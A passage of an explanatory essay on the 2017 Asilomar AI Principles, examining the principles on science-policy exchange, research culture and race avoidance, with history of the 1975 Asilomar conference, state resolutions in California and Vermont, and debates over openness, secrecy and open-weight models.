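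In the earlier example of two companies, each made $15 million more by skipping its safety tests. A $20 million fine for skipping them would leave a company $5 million worse off, whatever its rival did. But if the regulator caught only half the offenders, the average fine per offender would be $10 million, and skipping would be profitable again. Catching offenders takes people who understand AI, and governments had few such people in 2017.

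### The White House asks about AI

The White House had spent much of 2016 consulting people about AI. Between May and July its science office held five public workshops, in Seattle, Washington DC, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people came in person, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report that followed in October. The office also asked for written comments, and Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge, announced that they had received 161 and were publishing them.

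Most commenters who discussed regulation thought that broad rules for AI research or practice would be a mistake at that point. They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, for instance by updating vehicle safety standards to cover self-driving cars. The Council replied that agencies needed their own technical experts, including at senior level, to regulate AI products well. It recommended recruiting them and using exchange schemes that temporarily lend university staff to the government. Some departments had little money for research. The Department of Labor, which might have to deal with the effects of automation, had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health.

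AI safety researchers had also taken part. MIRI sent a submission, and its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the outcome "very promising" because the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Amodei and FLI's Richard Mallah spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control.

Scientists and policymakers were already in contact when the Asilomar conference began, but the officials involved were about to change. Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2017, 12 days after the conference ended and ten days before the full list of principles came out. Nobody could be sure that the new administration would act on the previous one's report. A call for continued exchange made sense then, although the principle names no government and would suit a signatory in any country.

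### Who takes part, and in what?

"Constructive and healthy exchange" does not specify who speaks for the researchers, who disagreed with one another. The officials who introduced the White House report thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, but the same report cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave it at least an even chance by 2040. A senator seeking advice after Asilomar would have heard about job losses from Weld and superintelligence from Yampolskiy.

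Researchers also have employers. Conn listed five members of the conference's panel on AI and law, including three from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI and none from a regulator. The policy panel was more mixed. It included an official from a United Nations institute, representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union, and Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the American intelligence services.

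Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor who spoke at the conference, thought AI researchers were well placed to "inform the discussion and help shape it" (Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview*). A Google engineer who explains to an official how a system fails is informing the discussion with knowledge the official lacks. If the same engineer recommends what Google's legal duties should be, they are helping to shape the discussion, and the official has reason to ask someone else too.

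The wording also leaves open whether the exchange should lead to regulation. A lobbyist arguing against any AI law and a researcher helping to draft one could both claim to be following the principle. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, signed the list but told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that she worried about turning some of the principles into policies. She compared writing a law to writing a utility function, the formula that determines which outcomes a robot prefers. In both cases the writer cannot foresee every situation, so the result may differ from what they intended.

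Dragan's comparison is a good argument against copying the principles into law, since "corner-cutting on safety standards" would not work as the definition of an offence. It is a weaker argument against regulation in general, because legislators can amend a law that works badly and courts can interpret it. Dragan did not use the comparison that way, and she asked for more nuanced policies.

The principle does not mention the public. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign partly for this reason. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, complained that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to obey the principles and to resolve their ambiguities sensibly. He wanted developers to tell everyone what their advanced systems were for and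 how they worked. He also wanted governments to look for undeclared AI systems by their heavy use of processors, electricity and network bandwidth, which would help regulators find out who had broken the rules.

### The conference of 1975

FLI chose a venue associated with an earlier debate about the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s. Blue and Hogan trace concern about the technique to 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting genes from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if such a hybrid escaped.

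Berg held a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 to discuss the biological hazards. The following year, a committee he chaired published a letter asking scientists to stop recombinant DNA research until they understood the dangers better. The scientists stopped, making this the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

At the famous conference in February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, spent four days working out how recombinant DNA research could safely resume. They settled on containment, with physical barriers to keep the new organisms in the laboratory and biological ones to make them less of a threat if they got out. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded.

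This was an encouraging precedent for anyone hoping that a government would adopt rules written by scientists, and the process took about a year. But the 1975 meeting had advantages that FLI's did not. The scientists had already stopped work and wanted to start again, so they had a reason to agree on something specific, whereas FLI did not call for a pause until 2023. They were also dealing with laboratory accidents, a kind of risk they knew how to reduce. And the government was paying for much of the research, so it could attach conditions to the money. Similar guidelines for government-funded AI research in 2017 would not have covered DeepMind and OpenAI, which relied on private money.

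Some of the people behind the original conference had doubts about repeating it. Many of them went to a follow-up meeting in 2000, with philosophers, historians, lawyers and officials. Blue and Hogan recount that the participants concluded the old model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for an easy consensus, and scientists now had commercial interests that made it harder to trust them to govern themselves. The row over genetically modified food had also shown that scientists' assurances about safety did not address ethical or economic objections.

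### Blue and Hogan's objection

Blue and Hogan argue that FLI revived the model without fixing its main faults. At an Asilomar-style meeting, experts decide which risks matter, propose a response and then present it to everyone else. The public and its regulators can react only after the experts have chosen the subject. Participants in a meeting about how to build a technology safely will probably not ask whether people want it or who should own it.

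Blue and Hogan think the 2017 conference was worse in one respect, because many of the people there had a financial interest in AI, while publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 conference. Berg had warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, it would "simply be too late" for this approach. Blue and Hogan also accuse FLI of promoting longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. They think this drew attention away from the harm that automated systems were already doing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

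They ask what the principle means by a "healthy" exchange, and they doubt that policymakers should be expected to get along with industry. Conflict can be useful in policymaking, and a regulator who never comes into conflict with companies may be doing little to regulate them.

The argument about who set the agenda is strong, because FLI chose the guests, compiled the first list of principles and kept the public out. Blue and Hogan's account of the meeting is less reliable. They write that many sessions were about whether innovation was permissible, how to get around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. Yet the session on law they quote was about how legal systems could "keep pace with AI", which sounds more like a request for new rules. They also name Meredith Whittaker among the critics of AI who were conspicuously absent, but Conn lists her in the group photograph. Kate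 Crawford, whose later book they cite on AI's environmental damage, was on the law panel.

These guests show that FLI did not invite only enthusiasts, though the public had chosen none of them.

FLI's later actions are the best reply to Blue and Hogan. If it had wanted industry to regulate itself, it would have been expected to oppose binding law, but it called for such law instead. In *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (2023), Aguirre implored Congress to regulate AI systems immediately. In February 2026 Tegmark asked lawmakers to act, saying that people's safety and basic rights must not depend on "a company's internal policy", according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a page that now links to its recent statements. That September FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and United Nations officials called for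 talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, the subject of Principle 18.

This answers the charge that FLI wanted to leave industry in control, at least from 2023 onwards. It cannot show what FLI or its corporate guests wanted in 2017. It also doesn't answer the complaint about agenda-setting, since an expert body that campaigns for a law still chooses which law to promote. But legislators have to vote on that law, and the public can remove legislators, whereas it had no way to remove anyone at Asilomar.

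### California and Vermont

In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles. He told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and that he had seen the legislature consider the subject only in narrow ways. He also pointed out that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles.

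The Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate on 30 August, according to the California Legislature's record of *ACR 215* (2018). Nobody voted against it. FLI called the resolution's passage a historic step and an example of the exchange that the third principle recommends.

The resolution's supporters seem to have wanted slightly different things. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Kiley said the resolution would help "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI, while Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's work on AI policy, said the world needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The two aims are compatible if safe products sell better, but a state that endorses race avoidance in order to stay ahead has not considered the fifth principle carefully.

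FLI called the resolution "legislation" in its announcement, which overstated its force. An Assembly Concurrent Resolution (ACR) is a joint statement by the two houses that does not go to the governor or create a law. According to its official summary, the California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) would "express the support of the Legislature" for the principles as guiding values. It did not change developers' legal duties or require legislators to follow the principles in later bills, though supporters of a bill based on the principles could remind legislators how they had voted.

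Josh Hoover, another Assembly member, tried again in June 2023 with a nearly identical text, ACR 96. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to its author. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) recorded no organisation for or against the measure.

The committee's staff read the principles somewhat loosely. They wrote that the list was meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 principles mentions profits. They also thought the measure did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, although they reproduced in full Principle 21, which is about "catastrophic or existential risks". Five years earlier, Kiley had valued the same text for its help with competitiveness. The wording that had won over 90% of the guests at Asilomar was also winning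 support in Sacramento.

The Assembly passed ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, but the resolution failed in the Senate. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on 23 August, the last action listed in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, mistakenly lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. The legislature's two-year session ended that day, so the date is probably when the resolution expired.

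Senators may have felt they had done enough. On the day they sent ACR 96 to committee, another AI resolution, *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), completed its passage. It backed the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and committed the California Legislature to examining and implementing the Blueprint's principles instead. The 2018 endorsement of the Asilomar list still stands.

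Aguirre, one of the conference's organisers, testified to Vermont legislators in 2021. A state task force had studied AI from 2018 to 2020, and a House committee then combined two bills into one that included many of the task force's recommendations. VPIRG's *AI Bill moves to VT Senate* reported that the House passed this bill, H.410, unanimously. It is unclear how much Aguirre's testimony contributed. H.410 became law in 2022 and, unlike California's resolution, created a state office to review the AI that Vermont's government used. The law did not cover work in private developers' laboratories.

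## What did a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency ask of rivals?

No law in 2017 set how much of their research private developers had to share with one another, so the Asilomar AI Principles relied on custom. The fourth principle, Research Culture, calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among AI researchers and developers, but it does not specify what they should be transparent about. A company could publish only its safety research, or it could also publish the methods that make its AI more capable.

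In July 2017, FLI's own article *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017) said that the principle "doesn't differentiate between collaboration on AI safety versus AI development", so people could interpret it broadly. Conn added that companies that work together on safety or standards still want to be first with a new product.

### One laboratory, two discoveries

A laboratory might discover a way to train AI systems with half the usual computing power and, in the same month, find a flaw in a safety test that most laboratories use. The test checks whether a system will explain how to make a poison, but systems that pass it in English would still give the recipe to anyone who asked in Welsh.

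If the principle covers only safety research, the laboratory should tell its rivals about the flaw but can keep the training method secret. This puts it at a fairly small disadvantage. The rivals save the expense of finding the flaw, but they have to repair their own systems, which may slow them down. If the principle covers all research, the laboratory should share the training method too, and every rival can then do twice as much training for the same money.

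The safety-only reading is harder to apply if the two discoveries are connected. If the flaw shows up only in systems trained by the new method, for example, the laboratory can't explain the flaw properly without describing the method, and a vague warning wouldn't much help anyone trying to check it.

The laboratory also has to decide whom to tell. If it describes the flaw on its website, poisoners can read about it. It could warn its rivals privately and wait to publish until they have repaired their systems, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in someone else's software. That would take cooperation and trust, but the public would not know about the flaw for a few months.

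### What people thought of it in 2017

Everyone Conn interviewed about the principle agreed with it. Their doubts were mostly about putting it into practice.

Greene, the Harvard psychologist, thought it was important to agree early. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that nobody yet knew which country or company would first have extremely powerful AI. He compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair arrangement is one you would choose without knowing who you were going to be. Most people in 2017 could comfortably say that such AI should serve everybody, but they might feel differently once they owned it. Greene therefore wanted to establish that expectation "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

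This is a good reason to agree on a norm early, even a vague one. But accepting a norm before it requires any sacrifice doesn't show that someone will keep to it later. By 2017, developers also had a fair idea of their chances in a race. Google and DeepMind could not be sure of winning, but they had much better odds than a university department.

Craw, the professor at Robert Gordon University, expected the principle to work better in universities than in companies, because universities don't have the same idea of competitive advantage. Conn noted that academics also keep ideas to themselves until they have secured a grant or a publication, so the difference is one of degree. But many university researchers have since left for companies, and 70% of researchers with new doctorates now go straight into industry, according to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025).

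Lin doubted that people working on AI formed a community that could share a culture. He called the field "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities", including programmers, roboticists and data scientists. Doctors, lawyers and architects must complete training, hold licences and follow codes of ethics. But anyone who can program can work on AI, he told Conn, whether at Google or in their mother's basement, so it is hard to say whom a professional code of ethics would cover.

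This is a serious obstacle to a culture that includes everybody who works on AI. It matters less for an understanding among the developers of the most advanced systems, because there are few of them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes access to leading models and computing power as concentrated in a small number of firms and elite institutions. The chief scientists of those firms could all meet in one room. Competition keeps the firms from sharing, and a common professional identity would not remove it.

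Havens, of the IEEE, loved the sentiment but wanted to know what such a culture was. He told Conn that the next sentence should be "Give me a next step to make that happen", but the principle includes no next step. He suggested that ethicists and manufacturers tell each other what information they need. For the laboratory with two discoveries, a next step might be a list of the safety findings that developers must report to one another, with a deadline.

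Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was more optimistic. He thought AI researchers already had remarkable norms of cooperation and transparency, citing their lively conferences, joint projects between universities and companies, and bloggers who called out bad practice. Industrial laboratories were publishing openly, and he saw this growing into a norm that put pressure on more secretive companies. Skilled researchers were also scarce enough to make demands of their employers, "from practical matters of salary and snacks to normative matters of openness".

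In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom explained why researchers might use that power to demand openness. Publishing lets them build a reputation among their peers and future employers, and the most talented young researchers have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to let them publish.

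A norm of openness backed by researchers' bargaining power can survive without much goodwill, because a company that breaks it may lose staff. But researchers who want to impress their peers will want to publish their most impressive work, which may well be a cheaper way to train AI. Their bargaining power therefore encouraged openness about all research, without favoring safety research.

### Openness towards the public

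The principle covers transparency only "among researchers and developers". Hibbard, who refused to sign, found only two principles that called for transparency towards anyone else. Principle 7 is about finding out why an AI system caused harm, and Principle 8 is about explaining judicial decisions involving AI. He considered both much too narrow, because the actions of advanced AI might be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

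Hibbard was particularly worried about persuasion. Many internet services are free because advertisers pay to put persuasive messages in them, and he expected companies to use the same business model for AI. People might adopt talking machines as constant companions, and children might learn to talk from them, without knowing whose messages the machines were passing on. Under Principle 12, people should be able to control the data they generate. Hibbard argued that they could not control how others used that data unless they knew what the AI systems were for.

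Hibbard expected two objections. The first was that openness about how AI works would help bad people build it. He answered that respectable companies also hide bad behaviour, as Volkswagen did with software that cheated emissions tests. He also cited a remark by Andrew Ng of Baidu that data, not algorithms, protects a company from its competitors, and that a better algorithm puts a competitor ahead by only a year or so. The second objection was that companies would lose their competitive advantage. Hibbard thought the stakes for humanity outweighed this.

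A company can tell the public what its system is for, as Hibbard wanted, without losing its lead. Admitting that a chatbot is designed to sell holidays does not help anyone else build one. But publicly explaining how the system works could give rivals the algorithms, and a year's lead is more valuable than Hibbard allowed, at least if the leader uses it to work on safety.

### How openness can tighten a race

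Bostrom used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing scientific ideas as promptly as possible. He argued that this would narrow the gap in capability between competitors. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build something close to the best AI in the world.

Publishing its methods shrinks the leading team's lead, which makes it harder for the team to stop and work on safety. Bostrom gave the example of a control mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of an advanced system is finished. If the leading team is eight months ahead, it can do this work and still finish first. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to two months, the same work will put it four months behind.

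Some safety measures also make a system perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A team with a long lead could accept the slowdown for a while and look for a better safeguard, but a team with a close rival might lose its lead as soon as it switched the safeguards on.

The more competitors there are, the more likely it also is that at least one is reckless. If each has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two competitors and 65% with ten.

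If the Research Culture principle covers all research, it can conflict with the Race Avoidance principle. A laboratory that shares a cheaper training method is being cooperative and transparent, but it is also helping its rivals catch up, which gives every laboratory, including itself, more reason to cut corners on safety.

Bostrom also saw arguments for openness. If very advanced AI is a long way off, rivals will have learned today's methods by then anyway, so publishing them now does little harm. Openness also lets outsiders examine a system and help make it safe. Bostrom suspected that developers need outside help more with safety than with performance, because a team soon finds out if its system performs badly but can go on believing that an unsafe system is safe. Developers may also be less inclined to rush if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. This last argument is hard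 to reconcile with publishing early and closing up later, because a company that can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share.

The argument also depends on the leader being careful. An eight-month lead makes nobody safer if the leading team skips the six months of work. In that case, openness might help by letting a more careful rival catch up.

Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, provided it did not reveal too much else. He also generally welcomed openness about a developer's values, goals and governance, since rivals who trust one another feel less pressure to compromise on safety. On his view, the laboratory should report the flaw in the safety test, tell people what it is trying to build, and think hard before publishing the training method.

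People connected with Asilomar could have read about this distinction before the conference. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an opinion piece on FLI's website, discussed Bostrom's paper and separated technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a program from them. She suggested that a company could still publish the code that specifies its AI's objective, so that the public could check it, and withhold the code that makes the AI good at achieving that objective.

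Krakovna suggested that the leading companies draw up joint guidelines on what to share. Five months later many of their senior people were at Asilomar, including three from DeepMind whom Bostrom thanked for comments on his paper. Yet the Research Culture principle does not distinguish between kinds of information. Perhaps nobody proposed such a distinction, or perhaps a more precise version could not get 90% support.

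### Publishing less

When Bostrom's paper came out, OpenAI had openness in its name, and researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code.

OpenAI soon became more cautious about publishing research. Jack Clark (2018) of OpenAI told Congress that April that the company had recently published its Charter. In it, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This is very close to the safety-only reading of the Research Culture principle.

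The same year, OpenAI removed from its mission statement a passage about being part of a larger community, which included the words "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The blogger Simon Willison showed this by comparing versions. OpenAI still announced plans, including some in the Charter. Bostrom's case for caution does not explain why OpenAI would drop that promise, because it was mainly about science and code, and he had favoured openness about plans.

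Some researchers were reconsidering openness too. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that Avin co-wrote, suggested studying ways to restrict access to research that criminals or hostile states could misuse. For example, a company might let customers use its AI without seeing the technical details, or laboratories might share certain results only with organisations that had good security and ethical standards. A year later, *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) recommended that laboratories and conferences try different publication rules and share what they learned. It also called for more study of the harm secrecy could do.

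In March 2023 OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model with a report on the model's capabilities and safety. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how OpenAI assembled the training data and trained the model. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", whereas the Charter had mentioned only safety and security. OpenAI did publish a separate document on its safety work, and planned to give more technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how much to reveal.

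It is hard to tell whether safety or commercial interest did more to make AI companies secretive. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected it to become "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also gives a less flattering explanation from other observers, who noticed that companies became secretive just as their models became worth money. Both explanations predict that a company will hide its training methods, but only a company worried about safety would report a flaw in a safety test even if this helped a competitor.

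Google DeepMind also became more restrictive about publishing research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Avin had hoped that researchers' scarcity would give them the bargaining power to keep their employers open, but it did not prevent these restrictions.

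The trend in conference papers is more encouraging. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers reporting experiments, the share that provided open code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. The analysis checked only whether a paper linked to its code, so some links may be dead or lead to incomplete code.

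The conferences later introduced checklists or guidelines to encourage better documentation, but Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that these sped up the improvement. Researchers had started to share more before anyone required it. This supports Greene's and Lin's belief that norms can change behaviour without penalties, although most academics have far less to lose by sharing code than a company with a product to protect.

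Craw's contrast between universities and companies also looks different in these papers. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but since 2018 papers with at least one industry author have more often been better documented. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, but the total number of papers grew tenfold over the decade, so companies may not be publishing fewer of them. Coakley and colleagues suspect, however, that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, companies could be documenting their papers better while keeping more of their best research secret.

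### Open weights

Some companies share their AI as open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, and run the model on their own computer or modify it. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models. So have Google and OpenAI, though they keep their main models closed. The best open models have been catching up with the best closed ones, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*.

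Most of these companies publish the finished weights without the training data or the source code. Some also withhold their evaluation methods. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* calls many supposedly open models "open in name only".

Open models do not necessarily come from a cooperative culture either. One developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said there was "hardly any collaboration" between big companies, because of commercial competition and monopoly. Another said that a large company can give a model away because it has other services to sell, whereas a start-up may have only the model. Governments also promote openness for their own reasons. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that the White House made openness a strategic priority in its 2025 AI plan, and that France has funded open-source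 software partly to become more competitive.

Open weights have mixed effects under Bostrom's argument. They give every competitor a capable system to build on, which tightens the race, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But they also let independent researchers test the system, as he wanted, although those researchers still can't see the data and methods that might explain their findings. A company can release a model's weights without disclosing how it made training cheaper, or that the usual safety test doesn't work in Welsh.

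## What did race avoidance mean in 2017?

The Future of Life Institute published the fifth principle, Race Avoidance, as a single sentence: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." If a laboratory keeps quiet about a flaw in a common safety test, its rivals are left relying on a test that does not work. Race Avoidance applies to this case more directly than Research Culture does, because it is specifically about safety.

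The sentence under the title "Race Avoidance" is only about how teams treat safety while they compete, although the title suggests that nobody should race at all. Two companies could each try to launch first and still comply, as long as they worked together to maintain their safety standards. People in 2017 also used "race" for other things, including a contest to build superintelligence and an arms race between countries.

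### Phrase by phrase

Read literally, the principle applies to teams, even when the same company owns them. Google owned two of the leading AI teams in 2017, Google Brain and DeepMind, and they needed the same computers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages between OpenAI's founders, includes one from that July in which Sutskever estimated that Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI. DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Sutskever had heard that Brain's researchers used up DeepMind's quotas when they ran their experiments.

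But teams rarely set their own deadlines. Executives and investors do, and few people would describe an investor as part of a team developing AI. An engineer may want six more months of testing but have no power to get them.

The word "should" makes the principle a recommendation and implies that teams can comply. Conn wrote in FLI's August 2017 article on the principle that companies cannot survive if they don't compete. She quoted Musk, who had recently said that companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor that races will crush one that doesn't. If he was right, telling companies to stop racing would have been pointless. Cooperating on safety was a smaller request, and a company could agree to it and stay in business.

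What counts as cooperating "actively" is less clear. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses "cooperate" in a technical sense. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in developing AI responsibly, which it could do without ever speaking to a rival. "Actively" seems to require some contact, such as warning a rival about a flaw or agreeing on a test. But Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree not to compete by cutting investment in safety and still compete in research. Conn called this "cooperative competition".

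Corner-cutting is deliberate, and Greene considered it simply selfish. A team that never realised it needed a test is not cutting corners, although its product may be just as dangerous. The principle therefore addresses haste but offers little protection against an honestly overconfident developer.

### Which safety standards?

Some products that might contain AI already had to meet safety standards in 2017. Carmakers, for example, had an international standard for the electronic systems in road vehicles. Laboratories training AI to play video games or hoping to build superintelligence had nothing similar. Even in 2019, Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI, whether from governments, the industry itself or international standards.

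FLI seems to have known that the safety standards did not exist yet. Seven months after conference attendees had agreed that teams should not cut corners on them, Conn ended her August article by asking how research teams worldwide could be encouraged to "develop safety standards together".

Havens, of the IEEE, wanted people to rethink what a safety standard was. He told Conn that developers should ask how their system would affect its users, everyone who came into contact with it along the supply chain, and other automated systems. For him, safety also included what happened to people's personal data. A household robot that never hurt anyone could still fail his standard if it sent recordings of its owners to an advertiser.

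Without a common standard, a team can only be said to cut corners relative to its own standard. Suppose company A would test its product for six months if it had no competition, and company B would test for one. Under pressure from each other, A cuts its testing to two months and B still does one. Only A has cut corners, even though its product is better tested than B's. If cooperation means helping each other keep to their own standards, A can go back to six months, but B never has to do more than one.

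A and B could instead agree on a minimum of four months. B would then have to do four times as much testing. But A could skip two months of tests that it thought necessary without breaking the agreement. The Race Avoidance principle is compatible with either arrangement.

### What developers did not have to do

The principle allows developers to work as fast as they like if their safety work keeps pace. They do not have to share what makes their AI more capable, so a laboratory that finds a cheaper training method can keep it secret. They also do not have to stop competing, although OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to do so in certain circumstances.

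They do not have to let anyone inspect their work either. Craw, the computing professor at Robert Gordon University, told Conn that cooperation would be "quite difficult to police" except by people accepting the principle, and that a lot would depend on who else was in the race. Conn raised the same problem when she asked how teams could get useful feedback from one another without revealing trade secrets, but she did not suggest an answer.

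These omissions made the principle easier to sign. They also mean that evidence of a race does not by itself show that anyone broke the principle.

### Four meanings of "race"

People connected with the conference were worried about several kinds of race, which call for different remedies.

| Kind of race | Who competes | What avoiding it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A rush to launch products | Companies | Enough safety work, whoever launches first |
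| A contest to build superintelligence | A few leading laboratories | A safe system at the first attempt |
| An arms race | States | Limits on weapons that rival states accept |
| A sprint past a dangerous threshold | Whoever is close to it | A deliberate slowdown |

The rush to launch products is the closest match to the principle's wording, and most of Conn's August article was about it. She thought developers in a hurry might not assess their programs properly, and the risks she listed ranged from unintended bias to an accidental catastrophe. Craw also spoke of people trying to "race for the product".

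Havens thought that careful companies would do better in such a race. He said that going through the standards would help them find ways to win customers' trust, and that a company that cut corners was also "cutting innovation". If this were always true, there would be little need for the principle, because companies would do the safety work out of self-interest and wouldn't have to cooperate. The difficult cases are those where a careful company loses sales, or where the product harms people who never bought it.

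The race to superintelligence has higher stakes and possibly a finish line. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who works on advanced AI, told Conn that if the race produced superintelligent AI, "it could pose an existential risk to humanity". She expected countries and companies with "a stake in secrecy" to be the main obstacle to cooperation. At least one organisation at Asilomar was openly trying to build superintelligence. Metz reported that OpenAI's goal was to create it with safeguards to stop it from getting out of control.

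Whether a race has an endpoint affects cooperation. A company that launches a bad phone can recall it, and a rival that lost this year can try again next year. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent advantage, nobody can try again. But Askell and colleagues warn that much of the discussion assumes an endpoint. AI development could also be a race with no final winner, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead.

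Bostrom spoke about control and governance in the conference's Saturday session on superintelligence. MIRI's February newsletter listed the talk as being on openness in AI. The topics are closely connected in his work, because openness can leave the leading team without the time it needs for safety. In his view, safety depended on how far apart the competitors were as well as on their standards, but the Race Avoidance principle covers only standards.

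### States and Principle 18

Some attendees were thinking about countries rather than companies. Dafoe, the political scientist, argued in a talk in Boston later in 2017 that superhuman AI was likely within the next several decades and would transform international politics. He thought it could be "profoundly destabilizing" and called for urgent research on what he named AI grand strategy, including the relations AI was likely to produce between states.

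Principle 18, under which an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", covers only part of this. It is meant to prevent the race itself, whereas the Race Avoidance principle is meant to keep developers from cutting corners on safety standards during a race.

The difference makes sense because few AI researchers wanted autonomous weapons to exist. In an earlier open letter, the Future of Life Institute compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and they have supported treaties against them. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The people at Asilomar could not treat AI in general this way, because many of them were trying to build it and most hoped for great benefits from it.

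A country can also race for better AI without building weapons. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 was in the news in July 2017. According to OpenAI (2024), the plan's aims included supporting agriculture and manufacturing as well as security and surveillance. Neither principle fits such a plan, because it is too broad for Principle 18 and the race avoidance principle addresses teams rather than governments. Chinese laboratories that carried out the plan would still be teams developing AI, but few of their researchers had been at Asilomar to discuss how such teams should behave.

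### Slowing down on purpose

Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and six other people were on the superintelligence panel on 7 January. *AI SUPERINTELLIGENCE* (Pepping, 2017) lists "How to slow it down" among the topics they covered. So deliberately slowing AI development was on the conference's agenda, even though it is missing from the research principles.

Slowing down differs from refusing to cut corners. A team that has passed every safety test it knows of may still decide to stop, because its next system could be the first that nobody knows how to test. The team would need some way to recognise such a system in advance, and either a large lead or an agreement with whoever was close behind.

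Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* claims that the panellists mostly agreed on the need for international governance of advanced AI. This is weak evidence because it comes from a campaigner for such governance, who also claims that all nine panellists agreed superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. Even if the panellists did want international governance, that does not show they agreed on a slowdown.

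Hassabis told Axios (2025) that the more AI turns into a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules for controlling it work only if most nations agree to them.

### How the meanings merged

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to separate the issue of companies racing to develop AI from that of an arms race. Its list of discussions has one article called "Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?" and another called "Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?" Some journalists noticed the distinction. GeekWire listed safety standards for AI as one concern and a weapons race between states as another.

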